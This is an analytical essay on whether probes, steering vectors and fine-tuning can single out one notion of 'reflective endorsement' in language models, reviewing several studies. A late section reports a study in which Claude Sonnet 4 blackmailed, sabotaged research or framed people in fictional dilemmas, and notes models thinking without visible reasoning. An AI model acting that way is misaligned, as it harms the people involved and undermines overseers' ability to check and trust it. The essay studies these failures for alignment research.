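Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses can't identify truth. Let *h* be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the correct answer, but it could also be whether the question mentions an animal. Now take a probe with *p*<sub>yes</sub> = *h* and *p*<sub>no</sub> = 1 − *h*, and substitute these values into the losses:

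- Consistency: (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0
- Confidence: min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0

Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal. Their first theorem states that the same is true for every *h*.

The second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. For any probe and any yes-or-no feature *g*, there is another probe with exactly the same loss whose answers match *g* on every question. The new probe keeps the original outputs where the original answer already matches *g*, and replaces both outputs with one minus their value everywhere else.

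Farquhar and colleagues first had to correct the confidence loss for this proof, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their version squares the smallest of *p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>yes</sub> and 1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>. If a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", its consistency and confidence losses are both 0.01. Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from yes to no but leaves both losses at 0.01.

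The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe can detect only features that the model represents along some direction, and most arbitrary features aren't represented this way. Which of the remaining features a probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues found no principled reason to expect any of these to favour truth.

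### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see which features three methods would pick out in practice: contrast-consistent search, the principal-component method, and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. They tested the methods on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5.

In the first experiment, the models read film reviews, and the correct answer was whether each review was positive. The researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, 50%. The two simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the contrast-consistent probes did so with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

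The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and largely missed the review's own sentiment. The version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

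In the third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to identify a text's topic, and a few worked examples showed that Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, in which case she gives the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, although they were accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5. This result is therefore weaker than the other two, but it is closer to the case of reflective endorsement, where the model also has to infer the reflecting person's view.

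Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe predicting Alice's stated opinion might be detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than reading the model's representation of Alice. In either case, the methods found something other than what the researchers wanted, and the losses did not show this.

Adding more rules might exclude the bananas and sheds, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude other people's beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough such features to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many.

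### A test with more natural distractions

Few real datasets end in random words, so the problem might have rarely mattered in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more natural features and a wider range of methods. Some methods prompt the model for an answer, with or without examples. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. Other methods train probes without labels, as Burns and colleagues did. Another trains a probe on an easy task with known answers, deciding which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the probe will also work on harder questions.

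The researchers first gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. They then added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

| Added feature | What changed | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
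| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three features. This is plausible, but they inferred its salience from the damage and didn't measure it separately.

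The other datasets contained two real features, and the prompt specified which one to report. One dataset consisted of political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when it was about factual correctness. This was also true of the probe trained on number comparisons, although its training labels were entirely about truth.

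The same thing happened with online comments that could be toxic or sexually explicit. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Clearly naming a concept in the prompt was not enough to select it. These results come from a small model that answered without reasoning first, and a current model would probably follow such a prompt better. The finding about probes is harder to dismiss, because a developer who trains a probe without labels relies on the same assumption in a model of any size.

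Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the methods. The first was an ensemble, which combines up to 256 probes in the hope that the right concept is among them. The second was to mix label-free training with training on the easy labelled task. Ensembles built from principal components were the only methods that avoided the political-leaning error on the political statements. According to the team's blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), these ensembles didn't help with the online comments. Mixed methods also did better in some tests but not in others.

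*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed an earlier fix, which was to sort the contrast pairs into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. This should remove the effect of a distracting feature, but Canavan and colleagues found that it made no appreciable difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

### Eight notions that all pass

The first theorem applies to reflective endorsement. A developer could write several hundred cases like Dana's and make contrast pairs from questions such as "On reflection, would she want to take the job?" For any one of the eight notions, if *h* is 1 for each case where that notion's answer is yes and 0 where it is no, the substitution gives zero loss. The same is true for a feature that tracks what each person's pastor thinks.

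People can rank many options, so their wishes have more structure than yes-or-no answers. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended contrast-consistent search to rankings, such as ordering countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. One aim was transitivity, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then C shouldn't rank above A. Comparing items in pairs doesn't guarantee this, so one of the paper's methods considers the whole list at once.

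Testing for transitivity rules out circular preferences but doesn't show which ranking is right. With ten options, there are 45 pairs to compare and about 35 trillion possible patterns of answers. Only about one pattern in ten million has no circles, but the patterns that pass include all 3,628,800 possible rankings of the ten options.

A probe passes this test automatically because it gives each option a number, and sorting options by a number can't produce a circle. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (2013) notes that any function that assigns a real number to each option induces a preference order. Even a direction chosen at random would rank Dana's options transitively. The converse is also true for a finite set of options. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) states the standard result that strict preferences fit some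 scoring function exactly when they are asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A. Negative transitivity means that if A isn't better than B and B isn't better than C, then A isn't better than C. Each of the eight notions could meet both conditions while putting Dana's options in a different order.

Consistency doesn't even distinguish a ranking from its reverse. Swapping all of a probe's yes and no answers leaves its loss under the corrected formula unchanged, so a search could return what Dana would reject instead of what she would approve. Burns and colleagues handled this in their evaluation by choosing whichever interpretation gave higher accuracy, which required labels. For reflective endorsement, a few obvious cases would be enough to fix the direction, but they would not help choose among notions that agree on those cases.

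The confidence loss may also penalise the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. If Horne is right about ideal selves, Greenie's reflection might support both marine biology and conservation work. A probe that gave 0.5 to both "Yes" and "No" here would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, while a probe that picked one career arbitrarily would have no loss.

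Canavan and colleagues found overconfidence of this kind when they mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer. A good method would have given confident scores to the maths and uncertain ones to the politics. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths, where 50% would mean that both kinds of claim had the same score distribution. Every method that worked without labels on the difficult questions scored below 60%. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A method that treats political opinions as facts would probably treat one ideal self's preferences as the person's only answer.

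A developer could add a stricter rule, such as requiring that further reflection wouldn't change the verdict. Unlike transitivity, this rule would exclude some notions. Dana's verdict after a week of thought would fail if she would change her mind after ten years. But the two versions of Dana who read Augustine and Hume in different orders could both pass. The rule also favours deep over shallow reflection, and whether to do that is one of the things the developer was trying to decide. The rule may be a good choice, but the developer would need to argue for it separately because it doesn't follow from logic.

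### Truth has easy cases that can correct a mistake

When a probe is meant to detect truth, developers can catch the error by asking questions whose answers they already know and rejecting a probe that reports Alice's opinion when Alice is wrong. They can also add distractions, as Farquhar and Canavan did. A probe that succeeds on easy labelled cases can still fail on harder ones, as the probe trained on comparing numbers showed. But the researchers could see each failure because they had correct answers for the test questions.

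Reflective endorsement also has easy cases. Fred wouldn't approve of covering the solar system in paperclips, and Dana wouldn't want someone to smash her violin for no reason. These cases are easy because nearly every notion leads to the same verdict, so they are useless for telling the notions apart. A probe could classify thousands of them correctly and still be tracking the shallow verdict, the congregation's verdict or something else that matches them on ordinary questions.

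When the notions disagree, developers can check only the least idealized ones. They could ask Dana for her decision, wait a week and ask again. But if a probe's answer about the job differed from the one Dana would give after full reflection, no experiment today would reveal it. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods can fail without anyone noticing even when the target is truth, since people would mostly use them where they can't check the answers. If the target were one of the deeper notions, they couldn't check any of the answers.

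The cases also differ because a probe that reports Alice's opinion instead of the truth doesn't answer the researchers' question, whereas one that reports what Dana would want after a week is correct under one reasonable reading of "on reflection". More knowledge about Dana wouldn't show that this reading was wrong.

Developers could write stories that state how each person's values would change, then label the stories according to the notion they prefer. This might work, and it is probably better than searching without labels. But the developers would have chosen the notion beforehand, and would only be using the labels to communicate their choice.

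### Could the most salient notion be a good one?

If consistency doesn't determine which concept gets selected, salience probably will. Salience is how strongly a feature stands out in a model's activations on a given set of inputs. Selection by salience might be less worrying than it sounds, because a notion of reflection that people use often and care about could well stand out. Burns and colleagues' method found truth without labels, on simple questions where truth was salient.

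*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this reply, because it deals with a vaguer human concept than truth. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, on the theory that such labels all express a single concept. In one test, the labels marked which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, and the only logical rule was that two replies can't each be better than the other. After fine-tuning on the labels it had produced, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% after fine-tuning on labels from individual people and 53.0% for contrast-consistent search.

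Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had trouble reproducing the algorithm. On the same chatbot data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. But they found that much simpler methods performed almost as well as training on correct labels. On this dataset, showing the model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several examples with correct labels. The model apparently needed little help to find the concept of a better reply, which supports the idea that this concept was already salient.

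Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method couldn't solve. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's usual idea of a good poem. The same could easily happen to someone who wants the congregation's verdict after many years of reflection but asks only what would be best "on reflection".

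The experiments also suggest that the most salient notion could be an unwelcome one. In both the 2023 and 2026 studies, a respected person's opinion drew methods away from the truth. A search for what Dana would want on reflection might therefore find what her pastor or a confident adviser wants for her, the influence Brandt's definition was meant to exclude. Political leaning was also more prominent than factual correctness, and many questions about how to live have a political side.

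Salience also depends on the inputs. The same activations contained both the sentiment of the film reviews and Alice's opinion, and adding one sentence to the prompt changed which was more salient. Even ordinary changes in wording can affect probes. On questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got more accurate probes from Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally. If the most salient notion of reflection changed between a prompt about careers and one about religion, developers couldn't rely on salience to select the same notion in both.

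To support the reply without Canavan's circular inference, researchers would first need to measure each notion's salience separately from the methods' results, for instance by how much of the variation in activations it accounts for, and use that to predict which notion label-free methods will select. They could then test the prediction by running several such methods on cases like Dana's, without specifying the conditions of reflection. The methods would have to select the same notion across different models, topics and wordings, and when the prompt includes a pastor's opinion that conflicts with it.

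Even if probes and prompts always selected the same notion, there would still need to be a separate reason to favour it. A notion could be salient because it is wise, but also because it is common in the training text, easy to compute or closely tied to other people's approval. Helpful replies are easier to check because human judges could compare the model's labels with their own and confirm that the salient concept was the one they wanted. For a shallow notion, people could check the model's verdicts against what they decide after a week. For a deep one, researchers would have to show that whatever makes a notion salient also makes it worth following, and none of these experiments tested that.

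## What steering and fine-tuning select

A probe only reads a model, so developers who used one to find a notion of reflective endorsement would still have to make the model act on it. Steering and fine-tuning both do that, and people can check the resulting change in behaviour. Different vectors can produce the same behaviour, and so can different concepts if they are tested only on cases where they lead to the same advice. Developers who get the advice they hoped for may therefore wrongly conclude that they have found the right concept.

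### From contrasting prompts to a vector

A steering vector usually comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) contrasted formality by pairing a request for a professional email about the quarter's results with a request to text a friend about them. They ran 50 pairs through a model and averaged the differences in activations at a middle layer to get the steering vector *v*.

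Differences that vary randomly from pair to pair mostly cancel out, leaving those that are the same in every pair, including ones nobody intended. A professional email is usually longer than a text message and often goes to a boss instead of a friend, so a vector built from pairs like this one would probably capture some length and deference along with the formality.

A developer could apply the same method to reflective endorsement by pairing "What would Dana want on reflection?" with "What does Dana want right now?", and creating similar pairs for many other people. The vector would contain whatever the model associates with reflection across these pairs, perhaps more time, better information and a cautious tone. Adding it while the model advises Dana might well change the advice, but the developer couldn't tell from that change alone which of these associations caused it.

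### Why several vectors can have the same effect

A model's output is a list of scores, called logits, one for each piece of text that could come next. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the push:

change in logits ≈ *α* · *J* · *v*

Here *α* is the steering strength and *J*, the Jacobian, is a table that records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction *v*<sub>0</sub>, so that *J* · *v*<sub>0</sub> = 0. Then:

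*J* · (*v* + *v*<sub>0</sub>) = *J* · *v* + *J* · *v*<sub>0</sub> = *J* · *v*

If an activation had only three numbers and the later layers did not use the third, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would have exactly the same effect, although they point in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.41, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

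Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that a unique steering vector can't be recovered from a model's behaviour, because adding any multiple of *v*<sub>0</sub> has no visible effect. Their algebra is right if at least one direction has no effect on the later layers' output. Such a direction might not exist, because *J*, the matrix that maps small changes in the activations to changes in the output, has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns.

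To estimate how many directions the later layers ignore, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation in about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B and about 130 of the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as ignored. This is weak evidence because 200 prompts, with one activation from each, can't vary in more than 199 directions. At least 90% of either space would therefore have shown no variation, however the model used it. Later layers could also react strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that later layers ignore.

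### Would weak steering give the same result?

Their main experiment covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in both models. For each trait, they added a random unit vector perpendicular to *v* and had the model answer 100 new prompts with and without it. Automatic classifiers scored how strongly the answers showed the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.2 negligible.

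The difference would be small if the later layers ignored the addition, but also if the addition was tiny. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of *v*. If it was 20, adding a vector of length 1 would turn *v* by less than three degrees, and almost any model would behave the same way afterwards.

Weak steering would also give this result. If *v* hardly changed the answers, then answers steered with *v* and answers steered with the altered vector would both resemble unsteered answers, and therefore each other. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot trait scores against steering strength, starting from zero. But they give no effect size for the difference between steered and unsteered answers, so it is hard to tell whether 0.12 is small compared with the effect of *v* itself.

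An appendix addresses the first problem by adding vectors as long as *v* and measuring the logits directly. These vectors moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. This counts against the paper's explanation, because the logits wouldn't move at all if the later layers ignored the added vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. But replacing *v* removes its effect as well as adding a new one, so it should move them further. If the two shifts are roughly at right angles, they combine by Pythagoras' theorem. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 113 units and the addition moved them by 118, so the replacement should move them by √(113² + 118²) ≈ 164. The measured distance was 166.

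The random additions therefore changed the output considerably, but apparently without consistently affecting the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest something similar when they compare the additions to turbulence in a steady wind. This supports a more modest claim, that a steering vector can contain a lot of irrelevant material and still shift the trait. When they repeated the comparison on several kinds of prompt, even this claim didn't always hold. On the kind they had used to build the vectors, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness was about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

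They also built a second vector for each trait, using the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The most surprising result was for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 but the effects differed by 0.19 standard deviations. One would expect a vector pointing partly in the opposite direction to make the text less positive. The scores could be similar because sentiment has several unrelated directions, or because neither vector had much effect. Comparing the results with unsteered text would help show which explanation is right.

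### Eight hundred ways to write code

A researcher found a clearer case in 2024 in a small open model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The researcher started with a steering vector that made the model answer questions in computer code, then searched for other vectors that produced similar activations eight layers later. Each new vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. Without steering, the model refused the test question in ordinary English, so weak steering can't explain the code.

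The model probably doesn't have 800 concepts of code. Readers of the result suggested that all the vectors share a small component. There may be one direction for code, with each vector containing a little of it and a lot of other material. For any set of vectors at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with the code direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors share that total equally, each has a cosine of at most √(1/800) ≈ 0.035.

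A cosine of 0.035 is small, but the vectors had lengths of around 20, so each could push the model by up to 20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector had a length of 7 and would give the same push with a cosine of 0.1. A cosine that low is plausible because the vector came from a search for anything that strongly changed the model, not from examples of code. This account would also explain why the later vectors stopped working when the researcher shrank them to length 7.

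If the vectors share a component, their average should also produce code, since averaging preserves the shared part and tends to cancel the rest. The average of 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, but averaging 20 vectors at right angles shrinks their length from 20 to about 4.5. When the researcher scaled the average back up, the model wrote code. The same check gave less consistent results for three other behaviours, including talking like an alien species.

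Another reader pointed out that the layers in between are nonlinear, so they can turn very different inputs into similar outputs. Activations eight layers later pointed in nearly the same direction under different code vectors, but not under random ones. The search was designed to find vectors with this property, so this doesn't explain why so many exist. The vectors could still share a component that the later layers amplify. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work in which a feature's connections to later layers predict whether it will steer the model.

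### Detecting a concept and changing it

The direction that best detects a concept may be a poor one for changing it, so steering along the direction of an accurate probe may not avoid these problems.

Suppose two numbers in the activation are each one unit higher, on average, in texts with some concept than in texts without it. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. A good probe relies almost entirely on the first number because the second is so noisy. If the two vary independently, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances, (1, 0.01). Steering along those weights would barely change the second number, although the concept normally changes both.

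Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w*<sub>λ</sub> ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup> · *Δμ*

*Δμ* is the difference between the two averages, *Σ* describes how activations vary among texts of the same kind, and *I* is the identity matrix. When *λ* is small, the direction corrects for this variation, as a good probe does. As *λ* grows, it approaches the direction of *Δμ*. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction could do better just because it disturbed the model more.

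In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages, but for sentiment it steered about as well. In Kwon's experiment on users' wishes, the difference of averages failed to steer, while a classifier's direction worked. A developer would therefore need to test any direction before relying on it.

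Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions and measured how often a wrong answer became an admission of ignorance. When a model's wrong answers had been inconsistent, this rate rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. They also included the kind of control that would have helped Venkatesh and Kurapath, a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text. It raised the rate by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the change came from the chosen direction.

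Detection also carried over between models better than control did. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to learn a translation from one model's activations to another's, then translated the directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Translated probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance accuracy, while translated steering directions, computed as differences of averages, kept 44 to 93% of their effect and usually did worse than the probes. Two models could therefore seem to share a notion of reflective endorsement when probed but respond differently when steered with it.

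### When the ambiguity matters

Having many vectors for one concept is mostly harmless. Someone who wants the model to write code can use any of the 800 vectors, provided the side effects are acceptable. Similarly, if ten vectors all made an AI follow what Dana would want after a week of thought, with her present beliefs, it wouldn't matter much which one the developers used.

The worry about reflective endorsement is that one set of examples may fit several concepts. Suppose the model represents the notions additively, with one vector, *u*<sub>depth</sub>, for deeper reflection and another, *u*<sub>info</sub>, for fuller information. In the developer's pairs, "on reflection" might suggest both to the model, while "right now" suggests neither. Every pair then contributes the same sum:

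*v* = *u*<sub>depth</sub> + *u*<sub>info</sub>

Five thousand pairs of this kind would give the same vector as fifty. The developers could add prompts that change only one of the two factors, but they would first have to notice that both were present.

Testing the vector's effects might not reveal the problem either. For many people, deeper reflection and fuller information lead to the same advice, so a vector for either one would pass the same tests as their sum. But Dana would take the job if she had only deeper reflection or only fuller information, and decline it if she had both. An AI steered with the sum might give her the opposite advice from one steered with either part, even though all three vectors had produced the same behavior in testing.

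A harmless ambiguity can also become harmful, because *J* depends on the prompt. The later layers might respond identically to two vectors on every test prompt but differently on a new one. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that collecting more prompts wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because all prompts depend on the same small set of directions. They assume this without measuring it. If they are wrong, more varied prompts could separate some of the vectors, but two vectors that seem equivalent could also produce different answers about someone like Dana. The number of test cases needed to find out depends on how often the notions lead to different answers.

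### Learning the value or the surface feature

Fine-tuning changes the weights instead of adding a vector, but developers still have to show through examples which concept they mean. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined what language models infer from examples that fit two explanations equally well. They contrast shallow preferences, such as liking formal language, with deep values, such as justice. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they describe deep values as things people want to want after reflection.

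Each test starts with a user's past choices between AI assistants. One user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The final question swaps the styles, so the choice is between an assistant that avoids harm and speaks informally and one that is fair and speaks formally. A model that attributes the earlier choices to avoiding harm will predict the first assistant, and a model that attributes them to the formal style will predict the second.

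On average, nine models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, and all scored below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which makes sense because every example had the same ambiguity. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%.

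When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched values to options with high accuracy. They had more trouble inferring which value lay behind a series of choices. Similarly, a model might be able to explain the difference between Dana's considered verdict and her present wish, but fail to work out which of the two a set of training examples was meant to teach.

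The study has important limits. Its "training" consisted of examples in the prompt, so the models' weights never changed, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Predicting from style wasn't strictly a mistake, since style explained the earlier choices perfectly. The human participants who checked the materials knew which value or combination of features to look for, so their accuracy doesn't show how often people would infer the value from the choices alone. The result is still a reason for caution about relying on examples, because when two explanations fit equally well, the model's existing tendencies determine which one it follows, and they may favour the more superficial one.

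Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a similar dependence when the weights did change. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed, so the fine-tuning examples must have been compatible with both sets of values. Developers could use this by explaining the intended notion of reflective endorsement before giving examples of it. Otherwise, earlier training text about reflection might determine which notion the model adopts.

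### Why reasons can teach more than examples

Anthropic researchers ran into this problem while trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%.

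Training helped much more when the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting. The rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from a set 28 times smaller, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. This suggests that training on advice about other people's choices can affect what a model does itself, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a notion of reflective endorsement.

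A likely explanation is that examples without reasons fit too many rules. A refusal to blackmail someone could reflect respect for people, a habit of avoiding suspicious emails, or a habit of doing nothing unusual. Giving the reasons for refusing eliminates some of these possibilities. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Reasons alone weren't enough, because without this step the model still misbehaved 19% of the time. The answers apparently had to express the intended values quite precisely, and developers can ensure that only if they have decided what those values are.

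Training on scenarios like the original tests lowered the misbehaviour they measured but did not improve results on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing that in Anthropic's experience alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many datasets to find the ones that worked. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers may find it harder to tell from a model's stated reasoning which values it has learned.

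Even the successful training doesn't show which notion of reflective endorsement a model would follow. Almost nobody would approve of blackmail under any of the notions, so the tests can't distinguish between them. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on cases where two notions agree, then test it on cases where they disagree, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did with values and styles. They could also repeat the training with reasons that mention, say, what Dana would regret once she knew the facts, and see whether the model's answers then favoured fuller information over deeper reflection.

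Whether a model adopts a standpoint as its own would need a separate test. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, then asked them what they believed and what Claude believes. The answers differed, even when the researchers added good examples of the assistant answering in line with the constitution. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude. A model could therefore learn to describe accurately what some person or character would endorse on reflection without consistently applying it to its own choices.

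## How far the notions diverge and what evidence could separate them

Most requests to an AI are as easy to judge as blackmail under any notion of reflective endorsement. If Dana wants a hymn transposed into a lower key, transposing it is acceptable under all eight notions. When conflicts are rare, developers have little evidence for telling the notions apart. It would hardly matter which notion a pointing method selected if the conflicts were always rare and minor, but they may not stay that way once an AI can change people's lives on a large scale.

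### Everyday requests and radical changes

Nobody appears to have measured how often notions of reflective endorsement disagree about real requests, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough guide. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. In such conversations, what users want at the time probably differs from what they would want on reflection. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and milder conflicts are presumably more common.

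Many everyday mistakes are also reversible. If an AI follows the wrong notion and Dana takes the job, she can resign. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should count.

The same paper shows why a more powerful AI would more often have to choose between a person's present and future values. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them, but if he became a believer, he would always want to see them. No way of acting is best by both standards. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that transposes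 hymns rarely faces such a choice, but one that could redesign schooling or alter people's brains would face it often, and afterwards there might be nobody left who still held the values it had overridden.

In a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth says an AI can safely use an approximation of what people want if the approximation is roughly right everywhere, but not if it is very wrong in some region. Two notions could agree on 99.9% of today's requests and still lead to completely different futures. How often they disagree therefore depends on which cases one counts, and a low rate among everyday requests is not very reassuring if the remaining cases include permanent changes to human nature.

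### How many examples would it take?

Suppose developers want to know which of two equally likely notions a set of labelled examples expresses. The notions disagree on a share *d* of cases, and each label is wrong with probability *e*. Where the notions agree, a label provides no evidence. Where they disagree, a correct label multiplies the odds of the intended notion by (1 − *e*)/*e*, and a wrong label divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the average evidence from each example is:

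*d* · [(1 − *e*) − *e*] · ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) = *d*(1 − 2*e*) ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)

If *d* = 0.02 and *e* = 0.1, each example adds an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 2.197 ≈ 0.035 to the log odds. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, or about 85 examples. If the notions disagree on only one case in a thousand, it takes about 1,700 examples.

These figures are averages, and the evidence comes in discrete steps, one for each example on which the notions disagree. With *d* = 0.02, there is an 18% chance that 85 examples contain no disagreement at all. One correct label on a disagreement gives odds of only 9 to 1, so passing 20 to 1 requires two more correct labels than wrong ones. That takes 125 examples on average, or 2,500 if *d* = 0.001.

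The number of examples needed also depends on the starting odds. In a comment on *Alignment By Default*, Byrnes imagines a stranger who shares no language with you and points to two power outlets in turn. You would assume the stranger meant power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver. Two examples are enough because the first concept is so much more prominent. If the intended notion is less prominent and starts at odds of 100 to 1 against, about 216 examples are needed instead of 85.

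Developers could label far fewer examples by choosing ones on which the notions disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes a family of learning algorithms that request labels only where the remaining hypotheses disagree. If the notions disagreed on every example, the average number of examples needed to pass 20 to 1 would fall to two or three. But to find those examples, developers would have to know what each notion implies about them. An ensemble of probes might supply some candidate notions, though the intended one may not be among them.

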